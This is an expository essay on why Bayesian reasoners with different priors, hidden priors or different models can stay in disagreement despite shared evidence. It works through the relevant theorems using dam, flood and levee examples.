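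If the second resident had given the higher rate a probability of zero, however, no number of floods would have raised it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone certain of the 10% rate and someone certain of the 1% rate both regard every finite record of floods as possible, but their predictions will never merge, because each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other expects. Nielsen and Stewart showed that when the condition fails, Bayesians can move further apart even with an infinite stream of shared evidence.

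A catastrophe that can happen only once does not provide such a stream of evidence. A safe century favours a 1% risk per century over a 10% risk by a factor of only 1.1, so someone who began with odds of 100 to 1 on the higher figure would need about 48 safe centuries to reach even odds. The theorem also puts no limit on how long two people's opinions can take to become close. For a risk of this kind, convergence depends on how a few pieces of evidence affect people who start far apart.

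### How one piece of evidence can widen the gap

Suppose one party puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25% and another at 0.1%, figures from a 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Both then see evidence that they agree is 100 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The first party's odds rise from 1:3 to 100:3, or about 97%. The second party's odds rise from 1:999 to 100:999, or about 9%.

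| Agreed likelihood ratio | First party | Second party | Gap in percentage points | First party's odds divided by second party's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no evidence yet | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 | 333 |
| 1/100 | 0.33% | 0.001% | 0.33 | 333 |
| 100 | 97.1% | 9.1% | 88.0 | 333 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 90.9% | 9.1 | 333 |

The gap has grown from about 25 percentage points to 88, although both parties updated correctly and agreed on what the evidence meant. The ratio between their odds is still 333, because the evidence multiplied both parties' odds by the same number. The gap in percentage points is small when both parties are near 0% or both are near 100%, and it can be very large when one is above 50% and the other is below. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would have reduced the gap to a third of a percentage point without resolving the disagreement between their priors.

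A wider gap after a discussion is therefore not by itself a sign that either side reasoned badly. It also doesn't mean that they disagree more about what to do. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 5%, the parties disagreed about it when their estimates were 25% and 0.1%, but should agree now that their estimates are 97% and 9%.

Both parties would still have expected the gap to shrink on average. Suppose the evidence appears half the time if the catastrophe is coming and 0.5% of the time if it is not. If the evidence does not appear, their estimates fall to 14.3% and 0.05%. The first party gives the evidence a 13% chance of appearing, so it expects an average gap of 23.8 percentage points. The second gives it a chance of about 0.5% and expects an average gap of 14.7 points. People with different priors can therefore both expect evidence to bring them closer and then find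 that it has moved them further apart.

### When the parties interpret the evidence differently

In the calculation above, both parties accepted the same likelihood ratio, but people often disagree about that too. Acemoglu and colleagues describe inspectors looking for a covert nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if the inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments. More of the same evidence can eventually make the programme seem less likely.

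A dam with an automatic alarm shows why such doubts can persist however much data arrives. If the alarm is wired correctly, it sounds on 80% of days when the dam is unsound and on 20% of days when it is sound. If it is wired backwards, these figures are reversed. Alice begins with a 50% chance that the dam is unsound and a 1% chance that the alarm is wired backwards. Bob begins with 1% and 10%. Both think the wiring is independent of the dam's condition.

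After several years, Alice and Bob both know that the alarm sounds on 80% of days. Either the dam is unsound and the alarm works, or the dam is sound and the wiring is backwards. Alice is 99% sure that the dam is unsound, while Bob puts the chance at about 8%. They agree about how often the alarm will sound in future, so their predictions have merged as Blackwell and Dubins said they would. But they still disagree about the dam, and further alarms can't resolve that disagreement.

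Bob's doubt about the wiring is considerable. If he had put it at one in a million, he would have ended up close to Alice. But Acemoglu and colleagues proved that small doubts about the evidence can still lead to substantial disagreement. They studied two people who see the same endless series of signals and are slightly unsure how often each signal appears in each state of the world. However small this uncertainty is, it can take a form that makes both people almost certain that they will end up with substantially different beliefs.

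Disagreement can persist because people eventually learn the exact long-run frequency of the signals. Each person then has to judge how likely that exact frequency was if the dam was sound and if it was unsound. Two people may both have expected a frequency close to 80% if the dam was unsound, yet disagree widely about how likely 79.3% was. Alice can be nearly sure that she will learn the truth and that Bob will not.

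Whether small doubts have this effect depends on how quickly a person's probabilities fall for frequencies further from the expected one. In the paper's main example, agreement is fragile if they fall slowly, like a power of the distance, but not if they fall as fast as a normal curve. Few people could say which describes their own beliefs. The result shows that people who share data are not guaranteed to agree, but it does not show that they will usually diverge. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that when the uncertainty is small, the two people's beliefs come close together and stay close for a long period before they may separate again. For a decision due this decade, that period of agreement may matter more than any later split.

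A similar problem arises when the evidence has fewer dimensions than the world it comes from. Suppose a street floods often if either its pump or its levee is defective, and residents see only the water. Alice starts with a 9% chance that the pump is defective and a 1% chance that the levee is, Bob starts with the reverse, and both rule out two defects at once. After many floods, both are sure that something is defective, but Alice now gives the pump a 90% chance of being defective and Bob gives it 10%. Their gap has grown from 8 points to 80. Isaac Loh and Gregory Phelan studied this kind of learning in people who keep a separate probability for each feature of the world and do not track how the features are correlated. Two such people with different priors can disagree more as they receive more identical information. Their model departs from full Bayesian reasoning, but tracking every combination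 of causes is probably beyond most people.

Shared evidence can also drive people apart when they agree on how reliable its source is. Freeborn and colleagues describe an earlier model by Freeborn in which people have many connected beliefs and agree on how those beliefs depend on each other and how reliable the evidence is. In this model, shared evidence brings their overall beliefs closer together, but it can still move them further apart on the one question they care about. They might make more progress by discussing the background beliefs that determine how they interpret the evidence.

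### What talk reveals when priors are hidden

When the parties also have private evidence, a listener who hears only a probability has to work out how much of it reflects that evidence and how much reflects the speaker's prior. In *Public Disagreement*, Sethi and Yildiz (2012) studied when repeated announcements let listeners separate the two. In their model, each person has a prior estimate of an unknown quantity and a private, imperfect measurement of it, and they all announce their estimates honestly in repeated rounds.

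If everyone knows everyone else's prior, one round of exchanging estimates is enough to share their information. Suppose Alice and Bob are estimating how many metres above the flood mark a river will crest, and each gives equal weight to their prior and to their own gauge reading. If Alice knows that Bob's prior estimate was 2 metres and he now says 1, his gauge must have read 0. Bob can work out Alice's reading in the same way. They then have the same information, and their estimates differ only because their priors do. With these weights, the final gap between their estimates is a third of the gap between their priors.

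But if the priors are hidden and unrelated to each other, talking can make two people disagree even though they have the same prior and the same evidence. In an example from the paper, here applied to the river, Alice and Bob both have a prior estimate of 1 metre and both gauges read 1 metre, so both say "1 metre". Alice believes that people like Bob have a prior estimate of about 2 metres on average, so she suspects that his gauge read low and lowers her estimate to 0.8 metres. Bob believes that people like Alice start at about 0 on average, so he suspects that her gauge read high and raises his estimate to 1.2 metres.

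Further talk does not help them, because each can calculate the other's second estimate from the two first ones, and later rounds only repeat that estimate. This is also an example of Lederman's point, since their priors are identical but neither knows it.

On average, people disagree less when they know each other's priors. With the same assumptions about Alice and Bob's backgrounds, Bob's final estimate would be 0.8 metres above Alice's on average if their priors were hidden and 0.67 metres above it if they were known. But two people with very different priors may end up closer if neither knows about the difference, and some pairs agree completely only because their priors are hidden.

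Talking can reveal each person's evidence if their priors are hidden but correlated. Alice and Bob may have based their priors partly on the same historical floods, so whoever has a high prior expects the other to have one too. Alice's reaction to Bob's first estimate then shows what prior she expected him to have. Bob can use this to work out her own prior, and then her gauge reading. By the third round, they announce the same estimates they would have reached by showing each other their readings. Sethi and Yildiz proved that this also works for larger groups, except in special cases, as long as each person's prior is correlated with at least one other person's. They add that people need far more statistical sophistication to do this than they would if the priors were known.

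Hidden, unrelated priors interfere most with learning in large groups. When a fixed amount of information is spread over very many people, each announcement contains so little of it that listeners attribute almost all the variation between announcements to priors. Any two people then remain about as far apart as their priors were. If the population consists of two communities whose members know the priors only of people in their own community, the first round of announcements can make the communities disagree on average even if they did not before. The smaller community is also less accurate for a time, because its members can interpret fewer of the announcements.

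Sethi and Yildiz assume throughout that each person thinks the other's prior contains no information about the river that their own lacks. In Hanson's model, pre-rational people must believe exactly this, and he thought the belief hard to justify. If Alice instead treated Bob's prior as evidence, she would have less reason to discount what he said.

### Groups that agree in every pair but share no prior

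Checking a group's members in pairs can't establish that the whole group shares a prior. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2025) proves that every pair can agree after exchanging all their evidence even though no single prior could have produced all the members' beliefs.

One of their examples has three people trying to identify a piece of metal. Each has narrowed it down to three possibilities, with these probabilities:

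| | Platinum | Iron | Bismuth | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 20% | 30% | – | aluminium 50% |
| Second person | – | 20% | 30% | copper 50% |
| Third person | 30% | – | 20% | gold 50% |

Any two of the three people have exactly one metal that they both consider possible. If the first and second people pool their evidence, only iron is left, and both become certain of it. The other two pairs likewise agree, one on platinum and the other on bismuth. But no single prior could produce all three sets of beliefs, because it would have to make iron more likely than platinum, platinum more likely than bismuth, and bismuth more likely than iron.

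The failure depends on which possibilities the people share. Here every pair shares one, but there is no metal that all three consider possible. Biesel and colleagues represent each person as a point, join two points if those people share a possibility, and fill in a triangle if all three people share one. Testing in pairs is reliable for every set of beliefs with a given pattern of overlaps exactly when the resulting shape has no hole like the one in an empty triangle. Larger groups can therefore fail in the same way. Four people in a ring, each sharing possibilities only with their two neighbours, can be compatible in every group of three and still have no common prior.

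A fourth person who thought the metal must be platinum, iron or bismuth would expose the inconsistency that already existed among the original three. She would have two metals in common with each of them, but no probabilities she could give would be compatible with everyone's, so she would visibly disagree with at least one of them.

If there is at least one possibility that everyone in the group takes seriously, agreement in every pair guarantees a common prior, and the whole group would agree after pooling its evidence. So if every pair agrees but the group has no common prior, then for every possibility, including the true one, someone in the group has ruled it out or never thought of it.

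## Models that leave out different variables

Two people can share a prior, trust each other and reason without error, yet learn nothing from each other's probabilities, because each leaves out the variable the other observes. For example, a dam might fail in a given year if and only if its wall is weak and a flood comes. The wall has a 20% chance of being weak, and there is an independent 50% chance of a flood. An engineer who considers only the wall finds that it is weak and puts the probability of failure at 50%, because dams like this with weak walls fail half the time. A hydrologist who considers only the flood sees one coming and puts the probability at 20%, because one flood in five causes such a dam to fail.

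The dam is certain to fail. If the engineer and the hydrologist each used both variables, they could infer what the other had seen, as the pair in the levee town could, and both would raise their estimates to 100%. But each uses a model that leaves out the other's variable, so neither learns anything from the other's estimate. The engineer stays at 50% and the hydrologist at 20%.

| Wall | Flood | Prior probability | Engineer says | Hydrologist says | Does the dam fail? |
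|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | yes | 10% | 50% | 20% | yes |
| weak | no | 10% | 50% | 0% | no |
| sound | yes | 40% | 0% | 20% | no |
| sound | no | 40% | 0% | 0% | no |

Both forecasters pass the usual test, which is whether events happen as often as they predict. In a thousand such years, the wall is weak in about 200, and the dam fails in about 100 of those, so the engineer's 50% matches how often it fails. There is a flood in about 500 of the thousand years, and the dam fails in 100 of those, so the hydrologist's 20% is just as reliable.

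### How a model turns variables into a probability

Mailath and Samuelson built a general framework for people like these. Each person has a *theory*, which gives the probability of the event for each combination of values that the variables in their model can take. These probabilities must equal the true conditional probabilities. The engineer's theory is therefore that the probability of failure is 50% if the wall is weak and 0 if it is sound.

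One way to picture this is as an unlimited record of past cases that everyone shares. The engineer sorts the record by the state of the wall, ignores everything else and counts how often the dam failed in each state. Because everyone uses the same record, they all start from the same probability of failure, here 10%, so any later disagreement comes from their models and not their priors.

People use information about a variable outside their model only as evidence about the variables inside it. If the engineer has not yet inspected the wall and hears that a flood is coming, he checks the record of past floods. The wall was weak in a fifth of them, the same share as in other years, so he keeps his estimate of the chance of failure at 10%. Someone who used both variables would raise it to 20%. The engineer does not count how often the dam failed in those floods, because that would put floods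 in his model. Mailath and Samuelson concede that such a person appears to be throwing away useful information.

As before, people in this framework repeatedly make honest announcements, but now they all speak at once. A listener doesn't have to know how a speaker arrived at a figure. The listener can find past cases in which the speaker announced the same figure and check what values the listener's own variables had. Mailath and Samuelson call this "unknown sense" because the speaker's reasoning may make sense even though the listener can't follow it. Their framework also covers "known nonsense", where the listener follows the reasoning but thinks it worthless, as an investor might with an astrologer's forecast.

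A listener can learn from a speaker's figure if the speaker has observed a variable that the listener cares about but hasn't seen, such as the result of a firm's drug trial. The listener can also learn from it if the speaker's variable is correlated with one of the listener's. For example, an investor who studies only company finances may still take note when the chief executive opens a secret bank account in the Cayman Islands. The engineer and the hydrologist cannot learn from each other in either way, because each has already seen the only variable they care about.

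If the two know each other's models, their final figures are common knowledge, and they still disagree. Aumann's theorem does not rule this out, even though they share a prior, because in his proof a posterior is the probability of the event given everything the person knows. The engineer may understand that "20%" means a flood is coming, but he still reports the probability given the wall alone.

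### When talk leaves people apart

Mailath and Samuelson show that the revisions come to an end if each person can make only finitely many different observations. They also show that anyone who reaches 0% or 100% is right, so two people can never be certain of opposite things. But one person's certainty may not convince the other. If the wall is sound and a flood is coming, the engineer correctly says 0% and the hydrologist stays at 20%. If two people have a common prior and complete models, a claim of certainty by one ends the disagreement at once.

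People can agree without having shared all the information that matters. Mailath and Samuelson prove a result about two people whose models differ and whose variables are independent. If the two agree in every state, then either nothing that one person observes and the other leaves out affects the forecasts, or some information that does affect them never comes out in the conversation. The two people with hidden coins, who both said 50% and stopped there, are an example of the second case. If the variables are correlated, people with different models can sometimes reach an agreement that uses all their information.

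Widening one person's model can increase a disagreement. If the engineer considers floods as well as the wall, he hears the hydrologist say "20%", infers that a flood is coming and raises his estimate to 100%. The hydrologist, who still considers only floods, stays at 20%. The gap between them grows from 30 percentage points to 80 because the engineer has learned the truth. In general, someone whose model covers everything that anyone in the conversation has observed will make the best possible use of the announcements, whatever the others do.

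Giving one person more information can even leave the other worse off. One of Mailath and Samuelson's examples can be illustrated with a pipe that has two valves. The pipe can burst only if the valves are set differently, in which case the probability of a burst is 80% in cold weather and 40% in warm weather. Alice's model includes both valves and the weather, but she sees only her own valve. Bob's model leaves out her valve. At first he sees only his own valve, whose setting is slightly correlated with the weather, so he tells Alice that the probability of a burst is 30% for one setting and 27% for the other. Alice can infer the setting from his figure, so she knows the pipe is safe whenever the valves match.

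Bob then gets a thermometer, and now says 40% in cold weather and 20% in warm weather, whichever way his valve is set. Alice learns the temperature from him but can no longer infer his valve's setting, and her final probability is wrong in every state. If Bob's model had included her valve, he could have worked out its setting from her first figure, and she could have learned everything from his next one. According to Mailath and Samuelson, this kind of harm can arise only when people have different models.

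### The truth can lie outside the range of opinions

An official who hears 50% from the engineer and 20% from the hydrologist might split the difference and plan for 35%. No average of the two can exceed 50%, so none comes near the correct figure of 100%. The dam is not a freak case. Mailath and Samuelson prove that the same thing must happen in some state whenever these conditions hold:

- there are finitely many variables, and every combination of their values is possible;
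- the variables in people's models together settle whether the event happens, and none of them is superfluous;
- someone has observed each of these variables;
- no variable is in more than one person's model, and nobody's model contains them all.

Anyone who knew the values of all the variables and used them all would give a probability of 0% or 100%. But each person's model is incomplete, so each of them sometimes gives a figure in between. The proof shows that there is always at least one state in which everyone does so at once, but it doesn't establish how common such states are. In the dam example, this happens in only one of the four states, the one in which the dam fails.

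Another of their examples has two variables, each with two equally likely values. One person models and observes only the first variable, and the other person only the second. Even someone who knew the values of both variables could not be certain whether the event would occur.

| First variable | Second variable | Probability using both | Person who models the first | Person who models the second |
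|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 87.5% | 50% | 56.25% |
| 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 56.25% | 56.25% |
| 1 | 1 | 87.5% | 56.25% | 50% |

The two people are never more than about six percentage points apart, and in half the states they agree exactly. But the correct figure is always at least 25 points outside their range, so an observer would be wrong to take their closeness as a sign that they were nearly right.

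A formula other than an average may recover the answer. For the dam, multiplying 50% by 20% and dividing by the starting probability of 10% gives 100%. But the right formula depends on how the variables combine. Suppose a second dam fails if either the wall is weak or a flood comes. An engineer who finds the wall sound puts the risk of failure at 50%, since a flood is still possible. A hydrologist who sees no flood coming puts it at 20%, since the wall may be weak. The two estimates are the same as for the first dam, but this dam is certain to stand.

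The two dams do have different starting probabilities, which an outsider could use. Both forecasters' figures are above the starting probability of 10% for the first dam and below that of 60% for the second. Knowing how far each forecaster has moved is therefore more informative than knowing only their final figures, but the outsider would still need to know how walls and floods combine, which neither forecaster knows. Mailath and Samuelson also prove that a formula can recover the pooled answer in every state only if a listener who uses all the variables could already work it out from the announcements.

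### How much overlap is enough

Now suppose the engineer and the hydrologist both consider the wall and the flood, and each adds another variable. The engineer adds the ground under the dam, and the hydrologist adds the phase of the moon, which has no effect on whether the dam fails. When the wall is weak and a flood comes, the dam fails 98% of the time on clay and 90% on sand. Otherwise, the dam holds. Clay and sand are equally common.

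The engineer sees a weak wall on clay and estimates the risk at 49%. The hydrologist sees a flood under a full moon and estimates it at 18.8%. After they share their estimates, the engineer infers that a flood is coming and raises his to 98%. The hydrologist infers that the wall is weak, but she raises hers only to 94% because her model leaves out the ground. Including the moon in her model does no harm. The gap between them shrinks from about 30 points to 4, and both end up close to the estimate they would have reached with every variable.

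Mailath and Samuelson prove a general version of this, in which people's models grow step by step and any variable that eventually enters one person's model eventually enters everyone's. Once the models have grown far enough, everyone's final probabilities will very likely be within any chosen distance of one another, however the information is spread among the people. This is because only a limited number of variables can matter much to any one event. Each of those eventually enters everyone's model or never enters anyone's, so the remaining differences between the models have little effect.

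The shared part can be a tiny fraction of each model, as long as it contains the variables that matter. The theorem does not specify how many variables that takes, so two people in an argument can't use it to check whether they have enough in common. It also doesn't guarantee that they will be right. If nobody has observed much, people with similar models will agree on a figure that is not very informative.

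People whose models share no variables can also end up with similar probabilities. One hydrologist might predict floods from rainfall in the hills and another from the height of the river upstream. If the probabilities their theories give for a flood are almost perfectly correlated, their final probabilities will almost certainly be close. Mailath and Samuelson compare the extreme case to two people describing the same model in different languages.

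The average opinion of a large crowd can come close to the truth even if each member has observed very little. In the last of these results, people's models and observations are drawn at random, every finite model has some chance of turning up, and announcements reveal all the relevant information. The error in the average is then at most a small margin plus the share of people whose models lack the important variables. If 30% of the crowd lack them, the average could be off by a little over 30 percentage points.

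The people with good models learn nearly the whole truth from the announcements. They don't persuade the others, but they pull the average towards the truth because there are many of them. When few people have the important variables, the group is what Mailath and Samuelson call a "dogmatic crowd", and no amount of information will move it.

These results assume that everyone's theory is correct about the variables it includes. The authors note that anyone who has no doubt in this framework is right, so their reasoners can never be "often wrong but never in doubt". Real people can be certain and mistaken, so conversations between people with different models may go worse than the theorems suggest.

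### Why people simplify differently

Mailath and Samuelson do not explain where different models come from. One possible source is that keeping track of many things at once takes effort, as Haghtalab, Jackson and Procaccia (2021) assume in *Belief polarization in a complex world*. If ten features of a situation matter about equally and a person can follow only seven, there are 120 possible sets of seven. Small chance differences in what each person has seen can determine which set they settle on.

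Their main example can be illustrated with dam inspectors. Every dam has one gauge, which belongs to one of ten equally common types and always shows correctly whether the dam is safe. For each type, half the dams are safe and half are unsafe. An inspector who has not learned to read a dam's gauge assumes that the dam is safe. Each unfamiliar type therefore leads to mistakes about 5% of all dams, so an inspector who knows seven types misjudges 15%.

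Two inspectors who have learned different sets of seven will disagree about 10% to 30% of dams. More inspections will not make them agree, because the two sets are equally accurate and learning more types isn't worth it to them. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that in some settings like this, two people who draw equally large samples from the same source have at least a 25% chance of disagreeing about more than a sixth of all cases, however large the samples are.

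These inspectors could easily help each other. An inspector calls a dam unsafe only after reading its gauge, so whenever the two disagree, the one who calls it unsafe is right. Different simplifications do less damage when each case depends on one feature that somebody understands. The engineer and the hydrologist had a harder problem because the danger came from a combination of two variables.

Something similar happens with real data. Haghtalab and colleagues cite an analysis in which Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess applied a statistical method that penalises extra variables to different random samples of the American Housing Survey. The method picked very different variables from sample to sample.

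As a remedy, Haghtalab and colleagues propose slightly changing the mix of cases people see. If some types of gauge came up a little more often, both inspectors would have a reason to learn those types. They prove that a small change like this can always bring people into near agreement if the samples are large enough. But whoever makes the change has to know which simplifications people are choosing between. The change also steers everyone towards a belief that is simpler and less accurate than others they might have held. Since the two inspectors are already equally accurate, consensus would stop them quarrelling about what to do without making either a better judge.

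Their paper also covers people whose past observations contradict each other. Two people can swap observations until 49.999% of what each has seen comes from the other, and with enough data both still keep almost exactly their original opinions. This is because each must answer yes or no in every case, and each goes with their own original observations, which are still a slight majority. If they stated probabilities instead, they would say something like 50.001% and 49.999%, and would hardly notice a difference. The result therefore applies mainly to people who think of a dam as simply safe or unsafe.

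Leaving variables out can be reasonable. *Competing Models* (Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2019) studies people who have the same data, use different sets of variables and compete for an asset that is worth more to a better predictor. With little data, the winner's model tends to have fewer variables than the true process. With plenty of data, it generally contains every relevant variable and perhaps some irrelevant ones. Catastrophes provide very little data, so specialists in them have reason to keep their models small, and small models can differ more in which variables they include.

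### When one party cannot express the other's belief

Unlike the engineer, who could add floods to his model, the parties that Kostka and Chudziak (2026) consider in *Explainable Belief Harmonization under Dynamic Epistemic Partitions* cannot add what their models leave out. In their example, sensors have to identify which of six surface conditions is present. A laser scanner can sort the conditions into three groups and a camera into two, while an ultrasonic sensor cannot tell any of them apart. Each sensor must give the same probability to every condition within a group.

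The scanner's model can therefore represent the sixth condition as much more likely than the fourth and fifth. The camera's model groups all three together, so it cannot represent that difference. Kostka and Chudziak conclude that such disagreement is structural, not irrational.

They use partitions more strictly than Aumann did. In his theorem, Alice can think one state in a cell is more likely than another, so she can adopt Bob's probability for any event. A sensor that must assign equal probability to all the conditions in a group cannot always make that adjustment.

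When a sensor loses some resolution, for instance because of rain, its old probabilities may no longer fit its new groups. Kostka and Chudziak's program then averages the probabilities within each new group. For example, if the camera's two groups merge, and each condition had a probability of 0.180 in one group and 0.153 in the other, all six conditions get 0.167. Kostka and Chudziak prove that this is the only repair that preserves the total probability of each new group. The probabilities need no repair when a sensor gains resolution. In 100 random changes of grouping, the program traced all 673 resulting misfits to distinctions that a sensor had just lost.

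This procedure, which they call belief harmonisation, makes each party's beliefs fit its own categories. It does not make the parties agree, and the averaging can discard useful knowledge. If the hydrologist had to treat weak and sound walls as equally likely, she would put the probability of failure at 50% on seeing a flood. In Mailath and Samuelson's framework she puts it at 20%, because she has learned from past failures how often floods cause them, even though she never thinks about walls.

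A more basic problem is how to tell whether two such parties agree. Biesel and colleagues raise this problem for people whose languages can only partly be translated into each other, but they do not settle which events to compare.

### Would a reasonable person not notice?

The engineer knows that the hydrologist is competent, and she has just doubled her estimate from 10% to 20%. He also has an unlimited record of past cases, so it seems he should look up what happened to the dam when she said 20%. A reader may suspect that the theory depends on his not doing so.

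Mailath and Samuelson answer that nobody has such a record. They assume one to give each person a correct theory, so that they can study the effect of incomplete models separately from that of scanty data. Real people have limited data and endlessly many variables to consider. Infinitely many models fit any set of data perfectly, and a person can attribute any surprise to something unobserved. No evidence will clearly refute a model or identify the right one, and someone who tried to include every variable could draw no conclusions. People therefore have to choose a model and reason as if only its variables mattered.

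The engineer's experience gives him no reason to doubt his model either. He expects half of all weak walls to fail, and half of them do. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) study when people who neglect seemingly irrelevant data will discover that their model of the world is wrong. Some people discover their mistake through the data they do look at. The engineer would not, because all the data he looks at match what he expects.

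Forecasters of inflation seem to behave in much this way. Mailath and Samuelson cite a study by Raffaella Giacomini, Vasiliki Skreta and Javier Turén of 75 professionals who predicted United States inflation for each year from 2007 to 2014 and could revise their predictions before and during the year. Most of the time they updated like Bayesians with different models, and they kept both their models and their disagreements, though less so in years of crisis. They learned the right answer only eight times, once for each year, but that is more feedback than forecasters of catastrophes get. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on how people revise their ideas about causes, finds the same pattern in theoretical work on people who persist with a wrong model, whose beliefs often fail to converge, and in particular fail to converge to the truth.

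The reply is less convincing when there are many outcomes to observe. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) describes a person who uses one model but drops it once the likelihood ratio in favour of a rival exceeds a set threshold. In each year with a weak wall, the engineer's model gives the outcome a probability of 50%, and a model with both variables gives it 100%, so the ratio doubles. If his threshold were 20, five such years would be enough to make him switch, provided someone had suggested the rival model to him.

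The engineer could also predict well without ever learning about floods. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies two parties who see different features of the same cases and share only their predictions. They do this over a long series of cases and learn the outcomes. They don't need a common prior, and neither has to understand what the other sees. Each party groups the past cases by the figure the other announced and checks their own predictions against the outcomes in each group. In the dam example, the hydrologist would find that whenever the engineer had said 50% and a flood had come, the dam had failed. The next time this happened, she would say 100%, even though she had never considered the walls.

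In effect, she has made the engineer's forecast a variable in her own model. Statisticians do something similar in stacked generalisation, which *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026) describes as training a second learner to combine other learners' predictions. Collina and colleagues show that combining the parties' first predictions is not always enough, and that they may have to respond to each other over several rounds.

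Their method assumes that whenever a forecast based on everyone's features would beat a constant guess, at least one party can beat that guess, even if only slightly, using only their own features. This assumption holds if the forecasts are weighted sums of the features, and the parties then do at least as well as the best weighted sum of all their features. It fails for the two hidden coins, because seeing one coin doesn't help predict whether the two match. Collina and colleagues prove that their approach does not work without this assumption.

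So a reasonable person would notice, given enough cases with known outcomes. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, there is no list of past occasions on which the engineer said 50% and the hydrologist said 20%. Without that list, Mailath and Samuelson's dogmatic reasoners are more realistic, but their assumption that each person's theory is correct is less so, because people were supposed to get their theories right from the same list. People who disagree about such a risk may leave out different variables and also be wrong about the ones they include.

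The reply also does not explain why the engineer should ignore a colleague he respects. Her changed estimate is a sign that one particular variable deserves a look, so he does not have to search infinitely many models for the right one. If he has studied her methods and thinks them worthless, he has a reason to ignore her estimate. If he doesn't know what she is looking at, he could ask her, but the rules of Mailath and Samuelson's conversation do not allow that.

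## Exchanging models and vocabularies instead of probabilities

The engineer who thinks only about the wall could ask the hydrologist why her estimate doubled. If she answers that a flood is coming and that floods bring down weak walls, he learns about a variable he had never considered and how it affects the wall. Both can then estimate 100%. But reasons are harder to combine than numbers, because two people's causal explanations may conflict, they may use the same word to mean different things, and a false explanation can be persuasive.

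### Hearing of a possibility for the first time

Economists say that someone is *unaware* of a possibility if it has never crossed their mind. To model this, they replace the single set of states of the world with several sets, some more detailed than others. Each person reasons with a set that leaves out whatever they have never thought of.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013), in *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, proved a version of Aumann's theorem for people whose awareness differs. They also studied the related result that people with a common prior will not trade merely because their information differs. When awareness differs, the two sides still cannot have common certainty, a concept close to common knowledge, that both strictly prefer to trade, but a common prior no longer rules out such trades in every state.

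Suppose a riverside house is worth $200,000 based on the considerations its owner and a buyer share. Only the owner has thought of erosion, which lowers her valuation to $190,000, and only the buyer has thought of a possible ferry stop, which raises his to $210,000. Both want to trade at $200,000, but each believes the other is indifferent because neither is aware of the other's reason. They therefore have no common certainty that both want the deal.

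Galanis (2018), in *Speculation Under Unawareness*, dropped one of that work's assumptions and still found that unawareness cannot produce speculation when there is common knowledge. Without common knowledge it can, because people who lack a concept cannot properly work out what someone else's decision reveals. Most of these models also assume that nobody suspects they are missing something, whereas a real owner might wonder why the buyer is so eager. Galanis cites Board and Chung's result that there is no trade if everyone believes there is something they are unaware of, or if everyone believes there is nothing. A general suspicion can therefore be enough to prevent trade, even if nobody can name the missing possibility.

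People who agree in a shared vocabulary may still hold different beliefs. *Unawareness of Theorems* describes two people whose posteriors, expressed in the vocabulary they share, are identical and common knowledge. One of them actually holds a different posterior because she is aware of a theorem that the other is not. Similarly, two neighbours might both put the risk of a levee breach at 10% when considering only rain and river levels. But one of them knows that burrowing animals weaken levees and has seen a burrow, so her actual estimate is 40%. Her neighbour can reason only about the 10% estimate.

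Biesel and colleagues call two people compatible if they agree on the relative probabilities of the possibilities they both consider. Suppose a levee has breached and Alice and Bob each have three possible causes in mind. Once Alice tells Bob about burrows, a cause he hadn't considered, they have to fit it in with the others.

| Cause of the breach | Alice | Bob | Joint prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| water over the top | 30% | 48% | 26.7% |
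| seepage | 20% | 32% | 17.8% |
| burrowing animals | 50% | – | 44.4% |
| collision with a barge | – | 20% | 11.1% |

Alice and Bob both think water over the top is one and a half times as likely as seepage, so their figures are compatible, and the last column is the only prior that fits both sets. If they had disagreed about the relative probabilities of the shared causes, no joint prior would have existed. If Bob had never thought of burrows and Alice had never thought of barges, they can both adopt this prior, provided each trusts the other's judgement about the unfamiliar cause. But if Bob had looked for burrows and found none, and Alice knew that no barge had passed, their pooled evidence leaves only water over the top and seepage, at 60% and 40%. They therefore have to tell each other whether they ruled a cause out or never considered it.

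### Merging two causal models

A *causal model* shows how causes combine, which a list of causes doesn't. The two dams discussed earlier led to the same pair of estimates because the estimates left this out, although one dam was certain to fail and the other was certain to stand. A causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and an equation that gives each effect's value for every combination of its direct causes. Anyone who has the model can work out what would happen if someone intervened, for instance by strengthening the wall.

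Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, asked when a policymaker can merge two experts' causal models. Building a new model from the experts' data would be better if they could supply it, but an expert's model usually distils years of experience and the data are no longer available.

In the easiest case, one model is a more detailed version of the other. One expert draws an arrow from rain to flooding, and another draws arrows from rain to the river level and from the river level to flooding. The second model *dominates* the first with respect to flooding if it meets these conditions:

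1. The direct causes of flooding in the simpler model are the nearest variables upstream of flooding, in the detailed model, that both models contain.
2. In the detailed model, outside influences can reach flooding only through those direct causes.
3. Whenever someone fixes the other shared variables at the same values in both models, both give the same answer about flooding.

Two models are fully compatible if, for every variable they share, one dominates the other and both give the variable the same range of values. The merged model takes each shared variable's equation from the dominating model and keeps all the other equations. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model has no causal loops and preserves every conclusion of either original. It also lets the policymaker evaluate a combined intervention on variables that no single expert had considered.

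Many real models fail this test. In one example, two experts advise an aid agency about famine, and both believe that rainfall affects crop yields. One thinks political conflict causes famine only by reducing yields, while the other thinks it causes famine directly. Neither model is a more detailed version of the other, so the agency can't merge them. It can only give each expert's model a probability based on how much it trusts that expert, and use those probabilities to choose an intervention.

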